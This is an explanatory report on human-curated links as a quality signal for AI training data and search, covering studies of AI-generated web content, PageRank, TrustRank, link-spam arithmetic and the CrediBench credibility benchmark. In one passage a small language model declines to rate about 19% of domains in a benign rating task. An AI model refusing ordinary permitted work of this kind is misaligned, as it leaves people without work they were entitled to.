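# Human-curated links as a quality signal for AI training and search as generated content grows

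## What curated links are and how much of the web is now generated

A curated link is a link, citation or listing that a person made because they judged the target worth pointing to. Examples include a chemist's citation of a paper, a reference added by a Wikipedia editor, and a blogger's list of favourite sites. Together, these links form a public record of what people thought worth reading, and machines can process it in bulk. Search engines have used this record to rank pages since the late 1990s, and developers of language models now also use it to decide which pages to collect and which to keep for training.

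A link is evidence of a page's quality mostly because it normally comes from someone who gains nothing if the page does well, whereas an author's praise for their own page is worth little. Linking also takes a little effort and risk. The linker has to find the page and read at least part of it, sends some readers away, and loses some of their trust if the page is bad. One link is weak evidence, since people also link out of friendship or to complain. Thousands of links from people who do not know one another are much stronger evidence, because their private reasons differ and the page is what they have in common. This reasoning fails when its assumptions are false, for instance when the linker is the author under another name, or when a program made the link without effort or risk to anyone.

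Hyperlinks are the most common form of curated link, and they vary the most in how much human judgment they reflect. A link in the middle of an essay usually reflects a decision, whereas a footer link that a template repeats on ten thousand pages reflects one decision at most. People compile editorial lists, such as a directory's entries or an encyclopedia's references, to a stated standard, and other editors can remove entries. A vote on a forum takes a single click, so one vote means little and only the total is informative. Scholarly citations take far more effort, and authors sign them and reviewers see them, but scholars also cite work to attack it. Webrings and blogrolls are small networks that people build by hand. The member sites of a webring each link to the next in a loop, and a blogroll is a blogger's list of other blogs they read. Members often know one another, which probably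 makes them more careful about whom they admit and certainly makes their links less independent. Editorial selection means any human choice of what to include, from a directory entry to an upvote.

### From a web page to a model, and to an answer

To use links in bulk, a program needs a link graph, in which the points are sites or pages and the arrows are the links between them. Large graphs usually have one point per host (a website as named in its address, such as en.wikipedia.org), but some merge all of an owner's hosts into a single domain, such as wikipedia.org. A program can compute how prominent each point is from the graph alone. PageRank, the best-known measure of prominence, gives a page a high score if important pages link to it.

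The map comes from a crawl, in which a program fetches pages and follows their links to fetch more. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes its crawls as an open archive, and most open training datasets draw on it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) counted 71 of these crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, averaging 2.74 billion page captures each.

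Suppose a gardening site publishes a page on pruning roses. Common Crawl's crawler finds it through a link from another site and stores a copy. A team building a training dataset downloads the archive, strips out menus and code, and filters what remains. Dolma, an open training dataset, uses a typical example of the simpler kind of quality filter. According to *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), it drops lines that lack final punctuation and rejects texts that are highly repetitive or contain too few common English words. Many teams also use a quality classifier, a small model that scores a page by its similarity to examples someone chose as good. If the page passes, it is used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict very large amounts of text. The page changes the model very slightly, and its effect is hard to remove afterward.

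The other path is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and a language model writes from them. When someone asks a chatbot when to prune roses, the system turns the question into a search, and a ranking program orders the matching pages. Links may be among its signals. The text of the top few pages goes into the model's input with the question, and the model writes its answer from that text, often citing it. This involves no training, so a page published this morning can affect an answer this afternoon.

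### Counting generated pages

AI training and search draw on the same supply of web pages, and more of that supply is now machine-generated. Content pollution is growth in the machine-generated share of a collection, whether or not the text is false. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, measured it using 49 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2021 to July 2026. The researchers drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each snapshot and ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

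The 10% and 35% figures differ mostly because a crawl contains many pages too old to have been written by a chatbot. But the 35% figure calls for caution. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and those pages are not a random subset of the web.

The share of pages flagged varied widely by type of domain. In the 2026 samples, Bestvater and colleagues flagged 9.35% of .com pages, 4.59% of .org pages, 1.03% of .edu pages and 0.76% of .gov pages. In early 2021, all four rates were about 1% or lower. The .gov figure represents about five flagged pages out of 669, which is enough to show that the rate is low but too few to establish a trend.

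*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured AI use on newly published websites. The team, from Stanford, Imperial College London and the Internet Archive, sampled addresses from the Archive's Wayback Machine for 33 monthly intervals between August 2022 and May 2025. They took the oldest stored copy of each page and ran its longest paragraph through Pangram v3, a commercial AI-text detector. By mid-2025, roughly 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. This figure is less comparable to Pew's 35% than it appears, because Pew's is an average over more than three and a half years of dated pages, while this one is from the end of a steep rise.

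In 2025, the search marketing firm Graphite estimated a higher share of generated content than Pew did. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, Graphite analysed 65,000 Common Crawl pages dated between January 2020 and May 2025 and found that generated articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024, and that the two then stayed roughly equal. Graphite sampled only articles and listicles, while Pew included all types of pages, such as forums, home pages and category pages. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* attributes most of the gap to this difference.

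Graphite and Pew also used different detectors. Graphite's detector, Surfer, wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of test articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. Graphite has since redone the work with three other detectors. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports a share of 49.9% for the first quarter of 2026, and the new method's estimates are on average 3.3 percentage points lower than the old one's. So the choice of detector explains little of the gap between Graphite's estimate of about half and Pew's of about a tenth.

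The remaining difference is that Pew's 10% is a stock, the share of everything in the archive at one moment, while Graphite's half is a flow, the share of what people published in one quarter. A stock can rise while the flow stays constant. For example, if 10% of a collection's pages are generated, a quarter of the pages are replaced each year, and half of the new pages are generated, the generated share after one year is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%. So the stock could still be rising even though Graphite found that the flow has been level since early 2025.

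The largest count of existing web pages shows a steep rise in the share that is AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues ran a detector on 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected for its errors. They estimated the share at about 24% in August 2026, and at 32.8% among English pages. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

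For English pages, this is more than three times Pew's figure, though both used the same archive and the same open detector. If a detector flags a share *s* of generated pages, a share *f* of human ones and a share *q* of all pages, the true share of generated pages is (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). Pew's *q* is 0.10, and its flags on pages from before ChatGPT suggest an *f* of about 0.01. Visokay and colleagues measured an *s* of 0.72 on a benchmark of fully generated English text. Those values give about 13%, which is a rough estimate because the two teams set the detector's threshold differently. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with under 500 characters of main text, which removes about two captures in five. Even if every generated page in Pew's sample were long enough to stay in, the share would rise only to about 22%. The rest of the difference probably comes from how each team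 extracted text and which pages it treated as English.

He and Govindan counted whole sites instead of pages. They assessed a site only if 15 of its pages had enough English prose, and called it generated if the detector's scores for those pages resembled the scores of sites they had built with language models. They classified 7.3% of 117,069 sites from Common Crawl as generated. The share was 2.0% for sites whose earliest sampled page dated from the second half of 2022, and 20.9% for those whose earliest dated from the first half of 2026. Every page they scored had already passed Dolma's quality filter, so a training filter of that kind lets fluent generated prose through.

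| Study | What it counted | Detector | Stock or flow | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram | Stock | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Longer pages, all languages, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for error | Stock | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | Flow | 35% |
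| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Pangram, Copyleaks, GPTZero | Flow | 49.9% |
| He and Govindan | Mostly generated sites, first archived in early 2026 | Binoculars | Flow | 20.9% |

### What the detectors get wrong

Detection errors can make a count too high or too low. When generated material is rare, false alarms outnumber misses. Suppose 50 sites in 1,000 are generated and a detector catches them all but also flags 1% of the other 950. About one flag in six is then wrong, as He and Govindan point out. Their own false alarms included htmlbible.com, which hosts the Bible. Detectors of this type flag predictable text, and language models can predict scripture almost word for word.

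Detectors can agree less closely than their raw agreement rate suggests. Pew Research Center ran 62,370 pages through Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 3.3, and the two agreed on 96% of them. But because people wrote most of the pages, the detectors would have agreed on about 90% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61.

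Detectors can also miss sites generated by newer models. In September 2026 He and Govindan built 67 sites with the current version of Wix's AI site builder, and their system, which relies on the open detector Binoculars, recognised none of them. It also missed the sites they made with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector classified all 1,320 pages in a separate test correctly, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, against about $300 for Binoculars. He and Govindan therefore treat their counts as lower bounds. They also suspect that the fall in their series from 25.0% in the first half of 2025 is due to newer models escaping detection rather than a real decline.

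The correction by Visokay and colleagues also has a weakness. They combined two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars, on English pages, but in the fitted model Binoculars did about as well as chance at telling human from generated pages. The estimate therefore depends largely on Open Pangram, whose assumed detection rate comes largely from benchmark texts written by 2023-era models. Their 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is surely too narrow to reflect the real uncertainty.

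Probably between a tenth and a third of the English pages in Common Crawl contain generated or AI-edited text, and among new pages the share is probably between a third and a half. Both are far below the 90% forecast for 2026 in a 2022 Europol report, according to Axios.

### Links, generated text and quality

Generated text is more common on domains with low PageRank. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank. In the top tier, about 900 domains including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. In the bottom tier, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, 27.5% did. The gap barely changed when they gave every tier the same mix of languages, domain types and page lengths.

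The lower share of generated pages on prominent domains is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use links as a marker of human writing, but it does not show that people avoid linking to generated pages. The comparison does not adjust for page age. Prominent domains have had years to gather links and probably hold more pages from before 2022, which alone would lower their share. Each page also takes its domain's tier, so a generated page on a popular platform counts as central even if nobody has linked to it.

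Generated pages also contain links, and Dolezal and colleagues tested whether they contain fewer than other pages. In their survey of American adults, 69.9% leaned towards agreeing that articles increasingly give answers without links to outside sources. The researchers removed menus, headers, footers and sidebars from each archived page, counted the remaining links per 1,000 words, and compared each month's average with that month's AI likelihood. They found no significant relation (ρ = −0.12, p = 0.48).

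With 33 monthly points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 in size to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a modest decline. The count also included every link remaining in the article body, even those to other pages of the same site. Still, nothing in it suggests that generated pages lack links, and a crawler will add those links to the graph whether or not a person chose the target.

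A generated page is not necessarily a bad one. Dolezal and colleagues had 50 people check factual claims from the sampled sites, and the rate of false claims did not rise significantly with AI likelihood (ρ = −0.19, p = 0.27). The test used the same small number of months, so it cannot rule out a difference. However, generated or assisted sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the rest, and their average positive-sentiment score was about twice as high.

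The sites that He and Govindan found vary widely. One group of 18 sites shares a single advertising account and holds over 290,000 posts, and each site credits all its articles to one invented author. The same category includes plumbers and clinics that used a language model to describe their services, and a reader looking for a plumber may be no worse off for it. Pew's category is broader still because it includes pages that people wrote themselves and then had a chatbot tidy.

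Developers have reason to care whether a person or a model wrote a text, even when it is accurate. In Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein said that models are capable because of what people put on the web without them, and asked what later models would learn from if people stopped producing knowledge independently. An accurate generated summary adds little independent knowledge. A person may still have good reason to link to it, because a link reflects that person's view of the page's worth, not who or what wrote it.

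## How trust is computed from links

A search engine has to combine billions of links into a score for each page. Many of the methods used are modified versions of PageRank, which Larry Page, Sergey Brin and two Stanford colleagues described in 1998. PageRank gives more weight to links from important pages. This is circular, because a page's importance depends on which pages link to it. A computer therefore gives every page a starting score and recalculates all the scores until the order of the pages stops changing, which takes about 20 rounds.

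Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the PageRank *r*(*p*) of a page *p* as:

*r*(*p*) = α · Σ *r*(*q*)/ω(*q*) + (1 − α)/*N*

The first term is the rank that reaches *p* through links. The sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*, and ω(*q*) is the number of pages that *q* links to, so a page with ten links passes a tenth of its rank through each. The decay factor α, usually 0.85, is the fraction of rank that pages pass along links. The second term is a fixed share that each of the *N* pages receives, regardless of its content or the pages that link to it.

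The equation also describes an imaginary reader who clicks at random. In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) have this reader follow a random link on the current page 85% of the time and jump to a random page anywhere on the web the other 15%. A page's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends on it in the long run. Without the random jump, a reader who reached a group of pages that linked only to one another would never leave, and those pages would end up with all the rank.

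### More pages, more rank

The fixed share that PageRank gives every page also leaves it open to manipulation. Each share is tiny, but someone who publishes a thousand pages receives a thousand shares and can use links to send them all to one place. PageRank therefore resists manipulation through a handful of pages, but not by someone who can easily create many. Gyöngyi and colleagues note that people at first considered it highly resistant because a small local change to the links barely moves the scores.

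Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina worked out how much a spammer gains. Their spammer has one target page and *k* boosting pages that exist only to raise it. The best arrangement turns out to be simple: every boosting page links to the target and to nothing else, the target links back to the boosting pages, and nothing links out of the group. The spammer may also have won some links from outside, for instance by posting on an unmoderated message board. Call the rank that arrives through those links λ. The target collects 85% of λ, 85% of the boosting pages' combined rank, and its own fixed share. Each boosting page collects its fixed share and an equal part of what the target sends back. Solving these equations together gives the target's rank:

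*p*₀ = [αλ + (1 − α)(α*k* + 1)/*N*] / (1 − α²)

With α = 0.85, 1,000 boosting pages and no outside links, the target's rank is about 460/*N*, or 460 times the average page's. Each further boosting page adds about 0.46/*N*, which is about three times the fixed share the page brings in, because rank circulates between the target and its boosters and counts again on each trip. Harmonic centrality, which scores a site by how few link steps separate it from all the others, has the same weakness, since every added page that links to a target raises the target's score.

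Money limits *k*. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina list the costs as domain registration, hosting, hardware and time. Language models have cut the time, at least for a spammer who wants each page to read like a real article, but have done little to reduce the other three.

Outside links can add a lot to the target's rank in this formula, and the spammer has much less control over them than over the boosting pages. A rank of λ arriving from outside does as much for the target as λ*N*/0.15 extra boosting pages. For example, if a page with 10,000 times the average rank has 50 links and one of them points to the target, it contributes a λ of 200/*N*, which is equivalent to over 1,300 boosting pages. If a defence removed the value of the boosting pages, the spammer could gain rank only through λ, which depends on what other people choose to link to.

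### Starting from checked sites

TrustRank is a defence of this kind. Gyöngyi and colleagues kept PageRank's equation but changed which sites receive the fixed share. Only sites that a person has examined and approved, called the seed set, receive it. All trust starts at these sites and spreads along links.

The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones, which Gyöngyi and colleagues call approximate isolation. People who make useful pages have little reason to link to spam, although spammers often link to good pages to look respectable. Gyöngyi and colleagues also describe two ways in which good pages come to link to bad ones. Spammers can post links on unmoderated message boards, or they can set up a honey pot, a set of pages that offers something useful, such as copies of Unix manuals, but also contains hidden links to their other pages. People link to the manuals in good faith,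 and the hidden links pass the resulting rank to the spam.

Checking sites is slow, so the first step is to choose which ones a person should check. A good choice, or "seed", is a site from which trust can reach many others, so its outgoing links matter more than its incoming ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues therefore reverse every link in the graph and run PageRank on the result. A site scores well on this "inverse PageRank" if it links to many sites that also link to many sites. The researchers also considered choosing the sites with the highest ordinary PageRank, because those are the ones searchers will see. In tests on artificial graphs, inverse PageRank was slightly better.

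A person then examines the top candidates and marks each as good or bad. The bad ones drop out, and the good ones share the starting trust equally. The last step is to spread it, using

*t* = α · *T* · *t* + (1 − α) · *d*

where *t* is the list of trust scores, *T* is the table of links, with each page's links weighted equally so that they add up to one, and *d* is the list of starting shares, which is zero for every site outside the seed set.

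Trust weakens as it passes along links, through dampening and splitting. Dampening multiplies trust by α at each link, so a site two links from a seed can receive at most α² of what the seed sends. Each additional link adds another chance of a mistake. Splitting divides a page's trust among the pages it links to, on the argument that people take more care over a short list of links than over a list of hundreds. If one good seed has two links and another has three, and both link to the same page, that page gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 before dampening.

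With this change, the boosting pages in the spammer example above have no starting share to pass on, so the second part of the formula becomes zero. The target's trust no longer depends on the number of boosting pages. It is αλ/(1 − α²), where λ now stands for trust that leaks in from outside.

### A web of seven pages

The paper's example is a web of seven pages, in which pages 1 to 4 are good and pages 5 to 7 are bad. The only link from a good page to a bad one runs from page 4 to page 5. Gyöngyi and colleagues first use this example to show why trust has to weaken. If a person has checked pages 1, 3 and 6 and found 1 and 3 good and 6 bad, the unchecked pages get a score of 1/2, meaning "don't know". Full trust, a score of 1, then goes to every page that a reader can reach from a good seed (page 1 or 3) within a set number of links.

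| Link steps allowed | Pairs of pages in the right order | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 of 21 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 19 of 21 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 21 of 21 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 17 of 21 | 4/5 | 1 |

Precision here is the share of trusted pages that are good, and recall is the share of good pages that are trusted. The first step adds page 2 to the trusted pages and the second adds page 4, at which point all the good pages and no bad ones are trusted. The third step follows the link from page 4 to page 5, which is bad but gets full trust. On the real web, nobody knows in advance which step will first reach a bad page, so reducing trust gradually with each step is safer than cutting it off after a fixed number.

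The full algorithm starts over with inverse PageRank, which ranks pages 2, 4 and 5 highest for human checking. A human reviewer rejects page 5. Pages 2 and 4 each start with half the trust, and 20 rounds with α = 0.85 produce the TrustRank scores below. The PageRank column is not in the paper. It applies the ordinary PageRank equation to the same links.

| Page | Kind | Links to | PageRank | TrustRank |
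|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | Good, seed | 3, 4 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 3 | Good | 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 4 | Good, seed | 5 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Bad | 6, 7 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 6 | Bad | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 7 | Bad | None | 0.06 | 0.05 |

TrustRank gets two pages badly wrong. Page 1 is good but scores zero because nobody checked it and no page links to it. Page 5 is bad but scores higher than page 3, a good page, because a seed links directly to it. Gyöngyi and colleagues acknowledge both errors. The seeds also barely reduced the bad pages' combined share, since the three bad pages hold 35% of all rank under PageRank and 34% of all trust under TrustRank. This is because a person correctly approved page 4 as a seed, which gave it half of the starting trust, but its only link sends that trust towards page 5.

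### The AltaVista test

TrustRank's success therefore depends on how rare such links are on the real web. Gyöngyi and colleagues tested it on everything that AltaVista, then a leading search engine, had crawled by August 2003. They grouped several billion pages into 31,003,946 sites and ran inverse PageRank on them.

The list of candidates was full of spam. Some spammers had copied the whole Open Directory, a large volunteer-edited list of websites, which gave their sites an enormous number of outgoing links. The researchers therefore took the top 25,000 candidates and dropped those not listed in any major web directory, which left about 7,900. They examined the first 1,250 by hand and kept 178 as seeds, which supplied the trust for 31 million sites. Each seed had to be free of spam and controlled by a clearly identifiable body, such as a university, government department or company, so that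 it was unlikely to turn into spam later.

To measure the result, the researchers drew a separate sample of 1,000 sites. They ranked all sites by PageRank, divided the list into 20 buckets that each held 5% of the total PageRank, and picked 50 sites from each bucket. The first bucket had only 86 sites, the second had 665, and the last had 5 million. Of the 1,000 sampled sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. The other 252 were empty, gone, duplicates, in languages the checker could not read, or hosts of many people's personal pages. Such hosts are hard to judge with any method that gives a whole site one score, because the site as a whole is neither good nor bad.

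Under PageRank, almost 20% of the sites in the second bucket were spam, and spam reached 50% in the ninth and tenth. When the sites were sorted by TrustRank into buckets of the same sizes, the top five contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from PageRank's second bucket fell seven buckets on average, while good sites mostly stayed where they were.

TrustRank was very good at keeping spam out of the few thousand most prominent sites but not much use for sorting the rest. In the eleventh bucket, 31% of the sites were spam. A search engine that trusted only the top ten buckets would have trusted 55% of the good sites in the sample, and 86% of the sampled sites it trusted would have been good. That is a small improvement, since 82% of the whole sample was good. These figures imply that the top ten buckets also contained about 55 of the 135 spam sites in the sample.

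No other site linked to 13,197,046 of the sites (43%), so the method had no information about them and gave them all a trust score of zero. The researchers considered this tolerable because such sites rank low in search results anyway, but it is a serious gap for someone who wants to find good but obscure pages.

The first author alone judged both the seeds and the test sample, after learning how by watching a search company's spam experts. The paper acknowledges the risk of bias. Each bucket's figure is also based on a few dozen sites, which is enough to make the gap between the top buckets convincing but not to establish the exact percentages.

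An independent test also found less spam near the top of the rankings with TrustRank than with PageRank. Wu, Goel and Davison (2006), in *Topical TrustRank*, used about 350,000 Swiss sites from the search engine search.ch, whose staff had labelled 3,589 sites as spam. PageRank put 90 of these in its top ten buckets, and TrustRank put 58 there. The improvement is smaller than might be expected from the AltaVista figures, for two likely reasons, both related to the seeds.

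The Swiss seeds were less clean. Wu and colleagues took 20,005 sites from a topic directory without checking each one, and 95 of them were on the company's own spam list. A large seed set covers more of the web but takes too long to check. Even so, in a second test on a crawl of 65 million pages, trust from about 194,000 seed pages never reached about 80% of the pages.

The distribution of seeds across subjects affects which pages are trusted. If seeds are grouped by topic, a page's overall trust score is the average of its scores from each group, weighted by the number of seeds in the group. A page in a subject with many seeds therefore scores higher than an equally good page in a subject with few. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a spammer who fools one sports site may outrank honest pages on image processing. They computed trust separately for each topic and added the results with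 equal weight, which reduced the number of spam sites in the top ten buckets to 42. Further refinements reduced it to 33. Splitting the seeds at random instead of by topic left 55 on average, so most of the gain came from the topics.

### How much trust leaks

A simple model, which does not come from any of these papers, illustrates how far TrustRank depends on approximate isolation. In this model, every site is either good or bad, and all seeds are good. Every site has at least one outgoing link, and bad sites link only to each other. The total trust of good sites is *G*, the total trust of bad sites is *B*, and α is 0.85. The share of good sites' links that go to bad sites is *e*, with each link weighted by the trust it carries.

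Bad sites have no starting trust. All they receive is 85% of their own trust, which goes round among them, and 85% of what the good sites leak:

*B* = 0.85*B* + 0.85*eG*

Rearranging gives *B*/*G* = 0.85*e*/0.15, or about 5.7*e*. The multiplier is this large because the bad sites keep passing the trust they receive to one another, losing only 15% at each step. If 1% of the good sites' trust-weighted links go to bad sites, the bad sites end up with about 5% of all trust. If 10% do, they end up with about 36%.

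For comparison, the next table includes what PageRank would give the same bad sites. Under PageRank, each bad site also receives the fixed share, so their total depends on how many there are.

| Good sites' links that go to bad sites (*e*) | Bad sites' share of trust (TrustRank) | Bad sites' share of rank if they are half of all sites (PageRank) | The same if they are 90% of all sites |
|---|---|---|---|
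| 0% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 1% | 5% | 53% | 91% |
| 5% | 22% | 61% | 92% |
| 10% | 36% | 68% | 94% |

The TrustRank formula does not include the number of bad sites. A spammer who uses a language model to turn one site into a million gains nothing from that alone, because the million sites share the trust that the one site would have had. The spammer would gain a lot from a few links from trusted sites. This is the best reason to expect a link-based score to keep working when text costs almost nothing to produce, but it applies only as long as *e* stays small.

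The assumption that bad sites never link to good ones is a worst case. If bad sites sent a fifth of their links to good sites, their share of trust at *e* = 10% would fall from 36% to 21%. A search engine could also lower the decay factor. Lowering it to 0.5 would reduce the multiplier from 5.7 to 1, but trust would fade before it reached good sites a few links away from a seed. In the seven-page web, *e* is about 33%, which explains why TrustRank did so badly there.

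Measurements of the real web suggest that *e* used to be low. In *Web Spam Detection*, Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues examined a May 2006 crawl of the .uk domain in which volunteers had labelled hosts as spam or normal. Normal hosts usually linked to no spam hosts. Incoming links distinguished the two groups most clearly. For more than 85% of spam hosts, over 70% of the labelled hosts that linked to them were spam. For more than 75% of normal hosts, the figure was under 20%.

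This evidence is twenty years old and has other weak points. The researchers used only hosts on which the volunteers agreed, and they counted whole categories such as police.uk and .gov.uk as normal without inspection. Both choices remove borderline cases, where careless links are most likely. The figures also count each linking host equally, whereas *e* weights links by trust, so one bad link on a very trusted site could matter more than thousands elsewhere.

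Generated text could raise *e*, even though publishing more pages does not itself raise trust. Pages of repeated keywords fooled search engines but rarely people, whereas a fluent generated article can fool people too. If people link to the article because they like it, the link is genuine and TrustRank works as intended. If they link without noticing that the article is wrong, or if a trusted site publishes generated articles whose links nobody checked, trust passes to pages that don't deserve it. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant fall in the number of links as generated text spread on new websites, so trust could still pass this way. Nobody seems to have measured how large either effect is.

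In the AltaVista test, a "bad" site was one built to deceive search engines. A plumber's honest site with generated text would therefore count as good, and so would a sincere site full of medical errors.

Seeds can also help find spam directly, through a measure called spam mass. A page's PageRank is a sum of contributions, each of which began as some page's fixed share and passed along links. Its spam mass is the part that began on bad pages. Suppose the target again has 1,000 boosting pages, plus outside links worth a λ of 20/*N*. About 88% of its rank began inside its own group, which marks it as spam even if its total rank looks legitimate. Nobody has a complete list of good pages, so in practice one estimates the good contribution from a known-good set and subtracts it from PageRank.

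Spam mass works well for detecting sites that inflated their own rank, but it often misses sites that tricked others into linking to them. On the seven-page web, page 5, a bad page, gets only 37% of its PageRank from bad pages, since most of the rest came through page 4. Page 3 is good but gets 34% from bad pages because one links to it. A search engine that punished every page above a threshold would have trouble separating these two pages, and a spammer could hurt a competitor by linking to it.

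### Links against text in CrediBench

PageRank and TrustRank use fixed rules for how trust passes through links. A newer approach trains a model on the link graph and a set of sites with known ratings, so that it learns which link patterns go with which ratings. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2025), presented at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2026, did this on a much larger scale than earlier work on credibility. It used Common Crawl to build monthly graphs for October to December 2024, each with 45 to 51 million domains and 1.0 to 1.2 billion links, and attached samples of each domain's text.

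The researchers set the program two tasks. The first is to label domains as credible or not, scored by the percentage it gets right. For this task, they combined eight existing lists into 662,575 labelled domains. The second is to predict a credibility score between 0 and 1 for news domains, measured by the average distance from the true score. The true scores cover 11,520 domains and merge ratings from six expert sources, including professional fact-checkers. For both tasks, the researchers trained on 60% of the labelled domains, tuned on 20% and tested on the remaining 20%.

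The links-only program was a graph neural network. It starts by giving each domain a list of random numbers, so it has no information about the domain's name or contents. It then repeatedly updates each domain's numbers from those of its neighbours, and learns from the labelled examples how much weight each neighbour should have. The text-only programs converted samples of a domain's pages into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and predicted from that. The combined version joined the two lists, and the version over time averaged them across the three months. These are the results for December 2024:

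| Information used | Accuracy, credible or not | Mean error, news score |
|---|---|---|
| None (same answer for every domain) | 53.0% | 0.167 |
| Links only | 68.9% | 0.128 |
| Text only, depending on the text model | 61.4–72.8% | 0.118–0.142 |
| Links and text | 83.6% | 0.111 |
| Links and text over three months | 85% | 0.107 |

Links alone carry information about credibility. They cut the average error on news scores by 23% compared with always giving the same score, while the best text model cut it by 29%. Adding links to that text model lowered the error only from 0.118 to 0.111, so for news sites the text apparently contains most of the information in the links. Links and text overlap much less on the credible-or-not task, where combining them scored over ten percentage points higher than the best text model alone. Three months of data added little to either task.

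Becchetti and colleagues compared links and text as ways to detect spam in a 2006 crawl of the .uk domain. Links alone caught 79.4% of spam hosts but wrongly flagged 9.0% of normal ones. Text alone caught 64.9% and wrongly flagged 3.7%. Using both caught 78.7% and wrongly flagged 5.7%, the best balance of the three.

Kondrup and colleagues also tested a program that used simple features such as the number of a domain's incoming and outgoing links. It reached only 56% accuracy, which suggests, in line with the idea behind PageRank, that who links to a site matters more than how many sites do. With 30 neighbours sampled at each step, the links-only program's error fell from 0.138 to 0.129 when its range increased from one link to three. The neighbours of a site's neighbours therefore help to judge it, which is an assumption behind both PageRank and TrustRank.

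Asking a language model for ratings was a poor substitute. Given a domain's name, GPT-5-mini reached 52.8% accuracy, no better than giving every domain the same rating, and it declined to rate about 19% of the domains in one set of queries. Web search cut the refusals to under 6% but raised the accuracy only to about 54%. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might have information about more sites.

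Links in these studies can be connections other than hyperlinks. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) connects two news domains when people share both in the same Telegram chats. Connected domains tended to have similar reliability, with a correlation-like coefficient of 0.22, where 0 would mean no tendency and 1 a perfect match. This tendency is weak for any single pair of sites but becomes useful when a program can combine many pairs.

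The 85% accuracy reported for CrediBench mostly measures how well a program can tell phishing sites, which are fake websites used to steal passwords or money, from legitimate ones. About 94% of the entries in the eight lists that supply its labels, before duplicates are removed, come from phishing-detection datasets, which contain roughly equal numbers of phishing and legitimate sites. A phishing site typically lasts days and has few honest links, so it is easier to detect than a well-established site that publishes falsehoods.

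The researchers also tested whether one kind of label can stand in for another. A program that learned only from phishing datasets scored 76.4% on the full test set, close to the 77.4% of a program that learned from everything. One that learned only from lists of misinformation sites scored 47.1%, worse than guessing. The phishing-trained program had an advantage because the test set was mostly phishing data, and the researchers did not run the more interesting test of that program on misinformation sites alone. Even so, the 47.1% score makes it doubtful that links reveal one general quality called credibility. For anyone interested in the quality of writing, the results on news scores, which rest on expert ratings of news outlets, are better evidence.

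Link patterns also went out of date quickly. The accuracy of a links-only program trained on October's graph fell from 73.0% to 47.5% when it rated domains in November's, and from November to December the drop was from 74.3% to 54.0%. A program that combined links with text lost at most 2.3 points. Kondrup and colleagues think the likely cause is turnover in the links, only 19% of which appeared in all three monthly graphs. Some of that turnover probably reflects which pages Common Crawl happened to visit, not what people added or removed. The random starting numbers may also have contributed to the drop, because a program can learn to recognise particular numbers instead of patterns of links. TrustRank has no learned weights that could go out of date, but Kondrup and colleagues did not include it, so how it would compare on the same data is unknown.

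New sites are the hardest case for every method in this section. Kondrup and colleagues removed domains with fewer than three links from their graphs, so their results don't cover such domains, and TrustRank gives no trust to a site without incoming links. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) point out that new domains have no reputation yet and that language models now produce material faster than people can rate it. They propose judging a domain from the articles it publishes, as fact-checkers do, without any prior knowledge of the site. This avoids the wait for links but relies on the text, which has become easy to imitate.

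The CrediBench labels don't record whether a person or a language model wrote a site's text, so a generated site could be in either class, depending on whether it was rated credible in one of the eight lists. The study is good evidence that links still carried information about credibility at the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. It does not measure whether people link less often to generated pages than to human-written ones.

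## Link centrality in collecting and filtering training text

Before a language model can learn from the page on pruning roses, Common Crawl has to fetch it and a team building a dataset has to keep it. Links already influence which pages Common Crawl fetches. The usual filters for training text use only the text itself, but several research groups have tested whether links would improve filtering too.

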